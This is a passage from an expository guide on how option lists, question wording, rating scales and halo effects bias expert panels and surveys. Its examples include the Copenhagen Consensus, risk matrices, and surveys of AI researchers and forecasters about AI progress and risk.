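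The longer list may not explain the whole change in ratings, because Bellamy and colleagues also changed the people and the criteria. Their participants came up with 61 criteria, including political, social and ethical ones that the Royal Society had left for later assessments. Aerosols scored very poorly on all three kinds. Participants also disagreed about what the options were for. Those who wanted to lower temperatures scored aerosols very highly on effectiveness, while those who wanted to reduce greenhouse gases scored them very poorly.

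Aerosols often ranked below biochar, although they had scored higher than biochar on three of the Royal Society's four criteria. The new criteria and participants are the more likely cause, since adding wind power to the list cannot explain the change. Adding wind power did show that the best geoengineering method may still be a worse choice than ordinary mitigation. Even excellent experts could not have found this by appraising geoengineering alone.

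Seven participants added nine options of their own, and four of the seven rated one of their own additions highest. The additions included afforestation and more efficient use of energy. A fixed list would have left out the first choice of a third of the panel. But the high scores are weak evidence that the additions were good, because people often added an option they already favoured.

### When a new option reorders the old ones

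Adding an option can also reverse the order of two others by arithmetic alone when the best option on the list scores 100 on each criterion and the worst scores 0. Suppose policy A costs 10 million euros and reduces an illness by 20%, while policy B costs 40 million and reduces it by 40%. Cost has a weight of 0.6 and effectiveness 0.4. With only these two policies, A scores 100 on cost and 0 on effectiveness, and B scores 0 on cost and 100 on effectiveness, so A ranks first with a weighted total of 60 to B's 40.

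Now the organiser adds policy C, which costs 110 million and reduces the illness by 45%. B's cost looks less bad than before, and B looks nearly as effective as C.

| Policy | Cost score | Effectiveness score | Overall, with C on the list | Overall, without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 74 | 40 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 40 | – |

B now beats A, although nobody has changed their mind about either. An organiser can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, or by asking for new weights whenever the range of costs or effects changes. Nutt's panel on nicotine used a related scale, on which the product most harmful on a given criterion scored 100 for it. If cigarettes had been left off the list, other products would have scored higher on the criteria where cigarettes had scored 100.

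### One policy or three entries

When experts divide probability, money or points among a list of entries, the number of entries affects their answers. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people seem to start from an equal share for every entry and then adjust too little towards what they believe. Fox and Clemen call the equal shares an ignorance prior and the resulting bias partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the organiser divides up, or partitions, the possibilities. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

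Fox and Clemen linked their findings to an older experiment, reported in *Fault Trees* by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978). Participants saw a list of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how often each was the cause. Those who saw six named causes attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Other participants saw a list without three of those causes, so their estimate for "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics also greatly underestimated this category. Partition dependence is one explanation, and another is that people forget causes that are not listed. Either would put an entry such as "any other policy" at a disadvantage against named policies.

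Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) developed the second explanation in *Support Theory*. They argue that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then

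s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

because naming the parts reminds people of cases they would have overlooked, or makes those cases more vivid.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. On average, they gave natural causes 58%. When the researchers asked about the parts separately, the students gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, which add up to 73%. Splitting a category raises the total estimate but does not always make it less accurate. In this case the higher total was closer to the truth, since more than 90% of deaths were natural.

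Doctors also give a set of diagnoses a higher total probability when more of them are named. For *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Donald Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with abdominal pain to hospital doctors and gave them two possible diagnoses and "none of the above". The doctors gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. A second group's list also named some other possible illnesses, and those doctors gave the added illnesses and "none of the above" a total of 69%.

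Both theories imply that an organiser can raise a policy's total share of support by splitting it up. A simple model of partition dependence is

stated share = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × believed share

where n is the number of entries and λ is the pull of an equal split, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Suppose experts think carbon pricing deserves 40% of a climate budget, efficiency standards 25%, subsidies 20% and research 15%, and that λ is 0.4. The organiser then replaces carbon pricing with three equally popular entries, for pricing in power generation, transport and industry.

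| Policy | Believed share | Stated share, four entries | Stated share, six entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon pricing, total | 40% | 34% | 44% |
| Carbon pricing, each entry | – | – | 14.7% |
| Efficiency standards | 25% | 25% | 21.7% |
| Subsidies | 20% | 22% | 18.7% |
| Research | 15% | 19% | 15.7% |

Splitting carbon pricing into three entries raises its total by ten percentage points and lowers the figure for every other policy. But each of the three entries now ranks below research, so a reader who looked only at the ranking would conclude that carbon pricing was the least popular idea on the list. An advocate could use the split to make carbon pricing look stronger if the published results gave totals, or weaker if they gave ranks.

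The value of λ here is invented, and a real panel might show a smaller effect, but the same pattern occurs when people allocate money. In *How Subjective Grouping of Options Influences Choice and Allocation*, Fox, Rebecca Ratner and Daniel Lieb (2005) asked people to divide a sum between one international charity and several local ones. The international charity got a much larger share when people first divided the money between "international" and "local" than when they saw all the charities in one list.

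Panels that score each option separately, say from 1 to 5, have no fixed total to divide, so a tendency to divide it equally cannot bias their scores in the same way. But splitting one policy into several options can still mislead readers of the results. Three versions of a popular policy, for example, may fill three of the top five places and make it seem to dominate the list.

### Abstract and concrete descriptions

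An option can be as vague as "a carbon tax" or specific enough to include the rate, the starting date and the industries that would pay. Bellamy and colleagues described their carbon market only as a new and expanded trading mechanism, and participants answered different questions when they scored its effectiveness. Those who assumed a successful global agreement scored it very highly, while those who doubted that governments would reach one or set a high enough carbon price scored it poorly. The cost of aerosols was also ambiguous. One participant put it at about a billion dollars and called this "terrifyingly good value for money", but that figure covered only delivery. Participants who included compensation for regions that suffered side effects scored aerosols poorly on cost.

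In these interviews, vagueness mostly added noise, because some participants imagined a good version of an option and others a bad one. Vagueness biases ratings if most of a panel imagines the good version, as may happen with idealised safety measures in surveys about AI. Detail can also push ratings in either direction, because it can make success easier to imagine, as support theory suggests, but also gives experts a price to object to.

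Experts may not rate an option as defined, even when the definition is precise. Bellamy and colleagues defined the aerosol option as a focus on research and development, but many of the objections were to deployment. One participant said that the ethics of a country acting alone were "tantamount to war", an objection that fits deployment better than laboratory research.

### The Copenhagen Consensus

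The best-known dispute about how organisers specify options concerns the Copenhagen Consensus of 2004. The Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg asked eight economists how governments could best spend an extra $50 billion to improve welfare, especially in developing countries. The panel included the Nobel laureates Robert Fogel, Douglass North and Vernon Smith. The economists read specialists' papers on ten global problems, heard critics of each paper and ranked 17 proposals, mainly by their costs and benefits. Lomborg published the papers and results in *Global Crises, Global Solutions* (2004).

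HIV prevention came first, with an estimated cost of $27 billion, followed by vitamin and mineral supplements, freer trade and malaria control. The three climate proposals came last: an "optimal" carbon tax, the Kyoto Protocol (a treaty that limited rich countries' emissions) and a higher carbon tax meant as insurance against the worst outcomes. The optimal tax would start at about $150 per tonne of carbon and rise to about $600 by 2100.

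The economist William Cline, who wrote the climate paper, estimated the benefits of the optimal tax would be about twice its costs. The panel agreed that global warming needed a response, but thought the costs of all three proposals would probably exceed their benefits and that abrupt cuts in emissions were needlessly expensive. Part of the disagreement was about discounting, which means giving future benefits less weight than present ones. A benefit of $1,000 in 100 years is worth $226 today at a discount rate of 1.5% a year, but less than $8 at 5%. Cline used a low rate, which his critics rejected.

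Thomas Schelling, a member of the panel, later said that it was misleading to put climate change at the bottom of the list. The panel had seen only drastic proposals, and Schelling would have ranked a more modest one higher. Robert Mendelsohn, an official critic of Cline's paper, thought the proposals were so far from the mainstream that the panel could only reject them, and worried that climate change had been set up to fail. The economist Jeffrey Sachs (2004), in *Seeking a Global Solution*, argued that a budget as small as $50 billion inherently favoured cheap, specific schemes over large projects. Lomborg replied that $50 billion was an optimistic but realistic example of what governments might spend.

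Cline had long advocated strong action on climate change, which counts against the suspicion that the organisers designed the climate proposals to lose. But an advocate's proposal can still be a poor test of a whole policy area. The panel judged two high carbon taxes and one treaty, yet readers of the published ranking could easily conclude that climate policy in general was a waste of money.

Lomborg's later exercises offer a partial test of Schelling's explanation. In 2008, a panel of economists ranked 30 proposals for a range of global problems. Research into low-carbon energy came 14th, while a programme of emission cuts alone came last. Specifying a climate proposal differently could therefore move it to the middle of the list. In 2009, five economists, including Schelling, ranked 15 responses to climate change alone. They put research into whitening clouds over the sea first and research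 into stratospheric aerosols third. They put global taxes on carbon dioxide of $0.50, $3 and $68 a tonne in the last three places.

In 2009 even a tax of 50 cents a tonne came 13th, which counts against the idea that a lower tax would have done well in 2004. The comparison is imperfect, because the lists and panels differed and the 2004 list had no modest tax. The later rankings suggest that changing the kind of policy, from taxes to research, mattered a great deal, and that changing only the size of the tax mattered much less. Research into aerosols was near the top of those rankings, whereas most of Bellamy's participants had ranked aerosols near the bottom. The economists were judging the return on a research budget, while many of Bellamy's participants were considering the effects of using the technology.

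## How do question wording and rating scales change the answers?

After settling the list of options, the organiser has to turn each one into a question and decide whether experts will answer by, for example, ticking a box, choosing a word, picking a number from 1 to 5 or giving a probability. These choices often affect the answers, which then reflect more than what the experts believe. When researchers changed "will be saved" to "will die" in a question for World Bank and British aid staff, the share who chose the riskier of two treatments nearly tripled. Much of the other evidence comes from the general public, and experts may be harder to sway.

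### Agreeing with a statement

Policy questionnaires often present a statement, such as "A licensing scheme would be feasible", and ask how far the expert agrees. The format is convenient because one scale fits every question. Ojanen and colleagues used it in their second round, and it is common in surveys on AI safety measures. Its best-known flaw is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Suppose 20% of a panel would agree with any statement and the other 80% is evenly divided over whether licensing is feasible. Then 60% will agree that it is feasible, but 60% would also have agreed that it is infeasible if the statement had been worded that way.

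*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) describes three explanations, each with some support, for why people tend to agree with survey statements. Some people are agreeable by temperament. Some take the statement to be the researcher's own view and defer to it. Others stop thinking early to save effort, and because people tend to look first for reasons a claim might be true, they end up agreeing. Experts have less reason than most people to defer to whoever wrote the questionnaire, but a busy professor with 60 statements to rate may well save effort in this way.

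Disagreement with a statement is also ambiguous. An expert may disagree that a policy would be "moderately effective" because they think it would be useless or because they think it would be highly effective. "Strongly disagree" can mean that the expert thinks the statement is far from the truth or only that they feel sure it is wrong. Saris and colleagues recommend asking about the quality directly, as in "How effective would this policy be?", with answers from "not at all effective" to "extremely effective".

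They compared the two formats in the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of the public in many countries. Each respondent answered the same questions in two formats, about an hour apart, and chance decided which version came second. The researchers then estimated

quality = reliability × validity

where reliability is the share of the variation in answers that is not random error, and validity is the share of the remaining variation that comes from people's opinions rather than from how they use the format. A quality of 0.5 means that differences of opinion explain half the variation in the answers.

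| Topic | Direct questions | Agree/disagree statements |
|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients, statements with "usually" | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.37 to 0.40 |
| How doctors treat patients, statements with "rarely" | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| Admitting immigrants, five-point agreement scale | 0.85 to 0.89 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Effects of immigration, five-point agreement scale | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.44 to 0.47 |
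| Effects of immigration, 11-point agreement scale | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.21 to 0.32 |

Offering people more levels of agreement made their answers worse. Organisers sometimes try to cancel out acquiescence by reversing half the statements, but this moves people who agree with everything to the middle of the scale, where they may not belong. The poor results for "rarely" also suggest that people make more mistakes with negative statements.

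The table leaves out one question, on whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. Its quality was only 0.21 when the researchers asked it directly, lower than with one of the agreement formats. This is probably because patients can't know the answer, and a better format doesn't help people who lack the knowledge.

The immigration results may exaggerate the advantage of direct questions because the two versions asked different things. One asked how many people the country should admit, and the other asked whether it should admit more. But direct questions also did better in the experiment on doctors and in another on people's jobs, where Belgium was the only one of ten countries to show the reverse. Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence* that the American National Election Study has also adopted direct questions.

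### Question order and anchors

An earlier question can change what people consider when they answer a later one. In 1948, the American pollsters Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked whether the United States should admit communist reporters from abroad. About 36% said yes when this question came first, compared with about 73% when it followed a question about whether communist countries should admit American reporters, presumably because people felt obliged to grant the other side what they had claimed for their own. Similarly, an expert who has just estimated the deaths from a chemical may rate a ban more favourably than one who has just estimated the ban's cost.

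Numbers that people have already seen have a similar effect, called anchoring. People start from such a number and adjust too little, even if it is plainly irrelevant. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) asked German legal professionals to roll a pair of dice, loaded to total either 3 or 9, before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled 3 gave an average sentence of about five months, compared with about eight months for those who rolled 9.

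An example, a previous estimate or the ends of a scale in a questionnaire can anchor experts' answers. Experts can also anchor on their own first answer, which is why Morgan asks for the best estimate last. Organisers can give each expert the options in a different random order so that order effects add noise rather than favour one option, but this does not remove an anchor that every expert sees.

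### Lives saved and lives lost

Organisers can describe the same result as a gain or a loss. According to prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point. They tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average outcome, but prefer a gamble to a sure loss.

In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) tested the effect of question wording on staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. The staff read that a new disease would infect 12,000 people and chose between two treatments. One group read that the first treatment would save 4,000 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 12,000 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read the same options described in terms of deaths. With the first treatment, 8,000 people would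 die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 12,000 would.

Of the 1,314 people who read about lives saved, 22% chose the risky treatment, compared with 65% of the 1,277 who read about deaths. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, seniority, training and whether people worked on health. Tversky and Kahneman had found 28% and 78% in their original experiment with students, so professional experience did little to reduce the effect.

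The two descriptions were not perfectly equivalent, because the first did not say that everyone not saved would die. Some readers may have assumed that many infected people would recover anyway. But Banuri and colleagues argue that this assumption should have made the gamble more attractive to the first group, and so narrowed the gap.

Later, 81 of the department's economists answered a similar questionnaire alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. When they answered alone, the loss wording made them 17% more likely to choose the risky treatment, a smaller effect than in the main survey. Discussing the question in pairs did not reduce the effect. That makes sense if neither partner saw the other wording, since they would have had no sign that the wording was influencing them. A safer question gives both figures, such as "4,000 will live and 8,000 will die".

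The label on a set of data can also change people's answers when there is a correct one. In another experiment, Banuri and colleagues showed staff a table of results. When the table was about a skin cream, 65% read it correctly, but only 45% did when the same numbers were about the minimum wage. People were more likely to get the minimum wage question right if the correct answer suited their views on inequality. For example, when the data showed that a higher minimum wage had made the poor poorer, those who most wanted equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less accurate than people with neutral views. Pairs who discussed the question were about 12% more accurate than individuals, although they were also seeing it for the second time.

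### What "likely" and "4 out of 5" can hide

Disagreement about what words like "likely" mean is a general problem, not limited to the small committee of science advisers in Morgan's example. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to prevent it by defining its terms. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

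David Budescu and colleagues (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked members of the American public what probabilities they thought sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. People read the probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and their interpretations varied with their politics and their views on climate change. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu and colleagues, 2014) found the same tendency in 24 countries. Putting the numerical range beside the word in each sentence brought readers closer to the intended meaning. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) also found that numbers, with or without words, conveyed probabilities better than words alone.

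Those studies are about how readers interpret words such as "likely", but experts on a panel also use these words to express their own estimates. Three experts who put a policy's chance of success at 55%, 70% and 95% may all tick "likely", and the panel will then appear unanimous.

Experts may interpret a score of 4 out of 5 differently unless the organiser says what a 4 means. One expert may save 5 for a nearly perfect policy, while another gives it to the best policy on the list. Saris and colleagues suspected that respondents using their 11-point scales had likewise imagined different extremes.

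Averaging scores can also mislead, because it treats every step on the scale as the same size. Suppose two experts use the scores 1 to 5 to mean cuts in harm of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 90%. If both give policy X a 3, they expect it to cut harm by 20%. If one gives policy Y a 1 and the other a 5, its average score is also 3, but the average cut they expect is 45.5%. The average score hides both their disagreement about Y and the larger cut they expect from it on average. Both would be visible if the experts had given percentages.

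### How a risk matrix can reverse a ranking

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of loss along the other. Experts place each risk in a cell, and the organiser ranks the cells by colour or by multiplying the band numbers. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), people in many industries use matrices without question and recommend them especially when data are scarce, which is also when organisers turn to expert panels.

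In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Tony Cox (2008) set out the mathematical case against them. Their basic fault is that all values within a band count as equal, so a small difference across a boundary matters more than a large difference within a band. Suppose an organiser measures probability and loss on scales from 0 to 1 and divides both at 0.33 and 0.66. Expected loss is probability times loss.

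| Option | Probability | Loss | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.34 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.116 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.304 |

The matrix ranks A as the greater risk, although B's expected loss is about 2.6 times as large. A's probability score is twice B's because A's probability falls just inside the middle band. B's loss is nearly three times A's, but its loss score is only 1.5 times as high. If an expert put A's probability at 0.32 instead, A's overall score would fall from 4 to 2 and the ranking would reverse. The panel's ranking therefore depends on a difference of two percentage points, which no expert could reliably judge for an untried policy.

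Cox also showed that matrices can do worse than random ranking if more probable risks tend to involve smaller losses. Suppose a matrix divides probability and loss into two bands each, split at 0.5, and each option's probability and loss add up to 0.75. An option with both figures below 0.5 scores 1 × 1 = 1, and its expected loss is more than 0.125. Every other option scores 2, and its expected loss is 0.125 or less. The matrix gets the order wrong whenever it ranks one option above another, so tossing a coin would be better. This example is extreme, but a negative relationship between probability and loss is common, since minor failures usually happen more often than disasters.

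Colouring the cells of a risk matrix can add further errors. According to JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, a review of risk matrices found that most of the papers it examined had coloured cells inconsistently, so that some red cells, which call for action, held smaller risks than some yellow ones. A carefully coloured matrix can still separate very large risks from very small ones, and filling it in may prompt a useful discussion. But experts who can say which side of 0.33 a probability lies on can usually give a rough range for it. Multiplying the ranges for probability and loss takes little more work and avoids the bands.

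### One forecast in several formats

Numbers remove the ambiguity of words, but the way an organiser asks for them also affects the answers. The clearest evidence from experts comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports a survey by the research organisation AI Impacts. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and randomly assigned them to different versions of many questions.

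For one question, respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half gave the number of years until the probability of this would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The rest gave the probability that it would happen by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. Anchoring may explain part of the gap, since mentioning 50 years suggests that it is a reasonable time to wait. The same pattern appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The published forecast, a 50% chance by 2047, combines both groups' answers, so it depends partly on how many people received each version of the question.

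An even larger gap appeared when the survey asked about occupations instead of tasks. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers by 2116, 69 years later than for every task. An occupation is either a complex task or a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ. People who received the occupations question had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest case may have led them to give a later final date. Also, only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Because the questions differ in several ways, we can't tell how much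 each difference mattered.

The survey also used three wordings for the risk that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. When asked about "future AI advances" in general, 47% of the 1,321 respondents put the risk at 10% or more. When asked about people's inability to control advanced AI, 51% of the 661 respondents did. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second probability should not be higher. Naming a cause may make it more vivid, as support theory predicts, but with samples of this size the four-point gap could also be chance.

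Even so, the median doubled, from 5% to 10%. Many people give round figures, so the median jumps from one round figure to the next once just over half the sample chooses the higher one. Headlines that gave a median of 5% could therefore have given 10% with hardly any change in the answers.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that some questions told respondents to assume human-level AI would eventually exist. The results give this objection little support. The question on AI's overall impact included that assumption, and 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, a smaller share than for any question specifically about extinction. Dietterich's broader complaint, that asking about extinction at all makes it seem a serious possibility, is harder to test because all these questions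 mentioned it.

### Percentages or odds

Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to format. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Others saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and then answered as odds of 1 in some number. Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

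Each format gives respondents different numbers to anchor on. People who think in percentages tend to choose whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. The examples in the other version drew attention to chances of one in many thousands or millions. Because the researchers changed the format and added examples at the same time, the comparison cannot show which change mattered more, or which answer is closer to the truth. Copying the scale of the examples could produce an estimate of 1 in 15 million as easily as avoiding decimals could produce one of 5%.

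AI researchers may be less susceptible, since they are used to working with numbers. Grace and colleagues point out that those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. If experience with small probabilities simply lowered people's estimates, one would expect the opposite. But nobody in their survey received the odds version, so its effect on experts is unknown. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways to elicit low probabilities among the institute's aims for future research.

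### Forecasting what other experts will say

In 2025 the institute began a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. The panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at that date, that each description best matched what had happened. The average prediction was 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The institute's report and public announcement at first presented these figures as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios themselves.

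Those are different quantities. If an expert gives rapid progress a probability of p, and expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share b to choose it if it doesn't, then

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to report it if it happens and 10% to report it if it doesn't. That expert would predict that 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of the panel will report rapid progress. An expert with the same beliefs who predicted the single most likely result would say 10%. Inferring an expert's beliefs from the predicted share also depends on the assumed error rate. A predicted share of 23% implies a 16% chance of rapid progress if 10% of the panel would report it wrongly, but only a 4% chance if 20% would.

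*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) criticised the reporting of this question. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that asking experts to predict the panel's verdict allowed the institute to reward accuracy. The institute can count the panel's votes in 2030 even if people still disagree about whether progress was rapid. Murphy at first defended calling the results probabilities, provided the report added that they referred to the best-matching scenario. After further criticism, the institute changed both the report and the announcement, which by 2 December 2025 stated that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

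The correction made the description match the question, but could not show how each panellist had understood the question. At least one later admitted to answering as if it were about the chance of rapid progress. If the institute had asked first for that chance, and separately for the panel's likely verdict, it would have had both an expert opinion and a forecast it could score.

Bouchard also suspected that the scenarios anchored the answers, because even the slow one included considerable progress, with AI able to do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots able to load a dishwasher. Murphy answered that experts who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. By late 2026 the slow scenario's software predictions no longer looked ambitious.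 But a scenario can anchor answers whether or not it comes true, and Bouchard was right that one version of a question cannot show how much its wording matters. To measure that, the institute would have to give some panellists a different set of scenarios and compare their answers.

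## Do experts judge risk, cost and chance of success separately?

An expert who thinks a policy is a good idea may rate it as safe, cheap and likely to succeed without thinking much about any of the three, even when the questions are clear. This is a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences ratings of separate qualities. In one experiment, students who read about the safety of nuclear power also came to see it as more beneficial, although the passage did not cover its benefits. There is less evidence about experts, but they seem to show the effect too, especially when they judge something new.

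### How one opinion counts three times

Suppose experts score an option from 1 to 5 on risk, cost and chance of success, with 5 always the best, so a 5 for risk means very safe. The organiser then adds or multiplies the three scores.

| Expert's view of the option | Risk, cost, success | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on everything | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Cheaper than average | 3, 4, 3 | 10 | 36 |
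| Average, but the expert likes it | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 64 |
| Average, but the expert dislikes it | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 8 |

Liking the option adds one point to each score, which raises the product from 27 (3 × 3 × 3) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4). A real one-point advantage in cost alone raises it only to 36 (4 × 3 × 3). An expert who likes the option scores it two points higher on each criterion than one who dislikes it, and the resulting product is eight times as large (64 versus 8).

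A halo effect also removes much of the benefit of asking three questions. If the error in each score has variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation r, then

variance of the error in the average = σ²(1 + 2r) / 3

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the variance is a third of that for a single score. If r is 0.8, the variance is 87% of that for a single score, so three scores are hardly more reliable than one.

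### The affect heuristic

In surveys, people tend to rate vaccines and X-rays as high in benefit and low in risk, and smoking and food additives as the reverse. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argued that in reality riskier activities probably tend to have higher benefits, since societies tend to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless. They proposed that people judge both risk and benefit partly by their good or bad feelings (affect) about an activity, which is quicker than weighing the evidence. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic.

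If the theory is right, people in a hurry should rely more on their feelings. To test this, the researchers asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, such as cars and pesticides. About half the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The rest could take as long as they liked.

Each student's ratings of risk and benefit had an average correlation of −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The researchers also checked, for each item, whether students who thought it riskier also thought it less beneficial. This is a better test of a halo effect, because the real risk of alcohol, for example, is the same whoever rates it. These correlations averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcohol, they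 were −0.71 and 0.07. The weak correlation without time pressure is encouraging for panels that work slowly, but experts rushing through a long questionnaire are more like the students under time pressure.

In a second experiment, more than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a passage about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. Students who read about the safety record of nuclear power lowered their average risk rating for it from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. Only half of the attempts to change a rating succeeded. In those cases, the rating that the passage did not address moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

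In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows the average change in the rating that the passage did not address.

| Subject of the passage | Rating not addressed | Average change, on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |
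| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 |

Three of the four results fit the theory, but learning that a technology has few benefits did not make it seem riskier, as the theory predicted it would. Efendic and colleagues suggest that this information may provoke little emotion, or that people know useless technologies are rarely very dangerous.

Neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect. People may instead take "risky" to mean "bad", or answer every question by judging whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The cause makes little difference to an organiser, because under all three explanations the risk score partly reflects the expert's view of the benefits.

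Sleboda and Lagerkvist's *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* reports a survey of 3,228 Swedes about five technologies, including vaccines and pesticides. Perceived harm and benefit to humans were negatively correlated among people who said they enjoyed thinking (−0.39 to −0.60) and positively correlated among those who said they did not (0.34 to 0.44). Sleboda and Lagerkvist had expected the opposite, because if the link between risk and benefit comes from a mental shortcut, people who enjoy thinking hard should show it less.

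Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, may explain part of this result. The survey measured enjoyment of thinking with 30 statements, 18 of them worded so that agreement lowered the score, so anyone who agreed with all 30 would have been placed in the low group. If the same people also tended to give high ratings to everything, their ratings of harm and benefit would rise together whatever they believed. Still, the survey gives no reason to think that thoughtful people, as most experts presumably are, avoid halo effects.

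### What the evidence says about experts

In a series of studies, Sokolowska and Sleboda (2015) compared experts with laypeople in *The Inverse Relation Between Risks and Benefits*. Expertise helped people judge risks and benefits separately when the consequences were scientifically well understood, but not when the subject was new and poorly understood, such as stem cell research. A related Polish paper by Sokołowska and Śleboda, *Zależność odwrotna*, used abortion as the well-understood case. Untried policies are usually more like stem cell research, in that their consequences are poorly understood.

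Sokolowska and Sleboda also found that feelings influenced general judgments of risk and benefit but not specific ones. This is a reason to ask experts to estimate a scheme's annual cost to the regulator in euros rather than rate it from 1 to 5.

Other research on whether expertise helps has had mixed results, which Sleboda and Lagerkvist call inconclusive. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, a Canadian follow-up to the American survey of toxicologists, found that toxicologists' technical judgments varied with their worldviews as well as their employer and gender. A general outlook may therefore influence technical answers even in people with years of training. But the experts in these studies judged hazards, not the cost and chance of success of policies, so the size of the halo effect on a policy panel is unknown.

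### Expecting what one hopes for

Desirability bias is the tendency to think an outcome more likely because one wants it to happen. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, analysed six Delphi studies and found that, compared with developments they felt neutral about, participants gave higher probabilities to those they wanted and lower probabilities to those they did not want. The bias shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear. If most of a panel wants the same thing, the summary that experts see between rounds will contain the same bias, so it gives them little reason to correct their answers.

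Desirable developments may also actually be more likely, because people work to bring them about. An organiser can avoid this problem by comparing experts who rate the same development and checking whether those who want it most also think it most likely. The Delphi study of European AI regulation collected the ratings needed for this check. Ecken and colleagues recommend estimating the size of the bias after a study and reporting it with the results.

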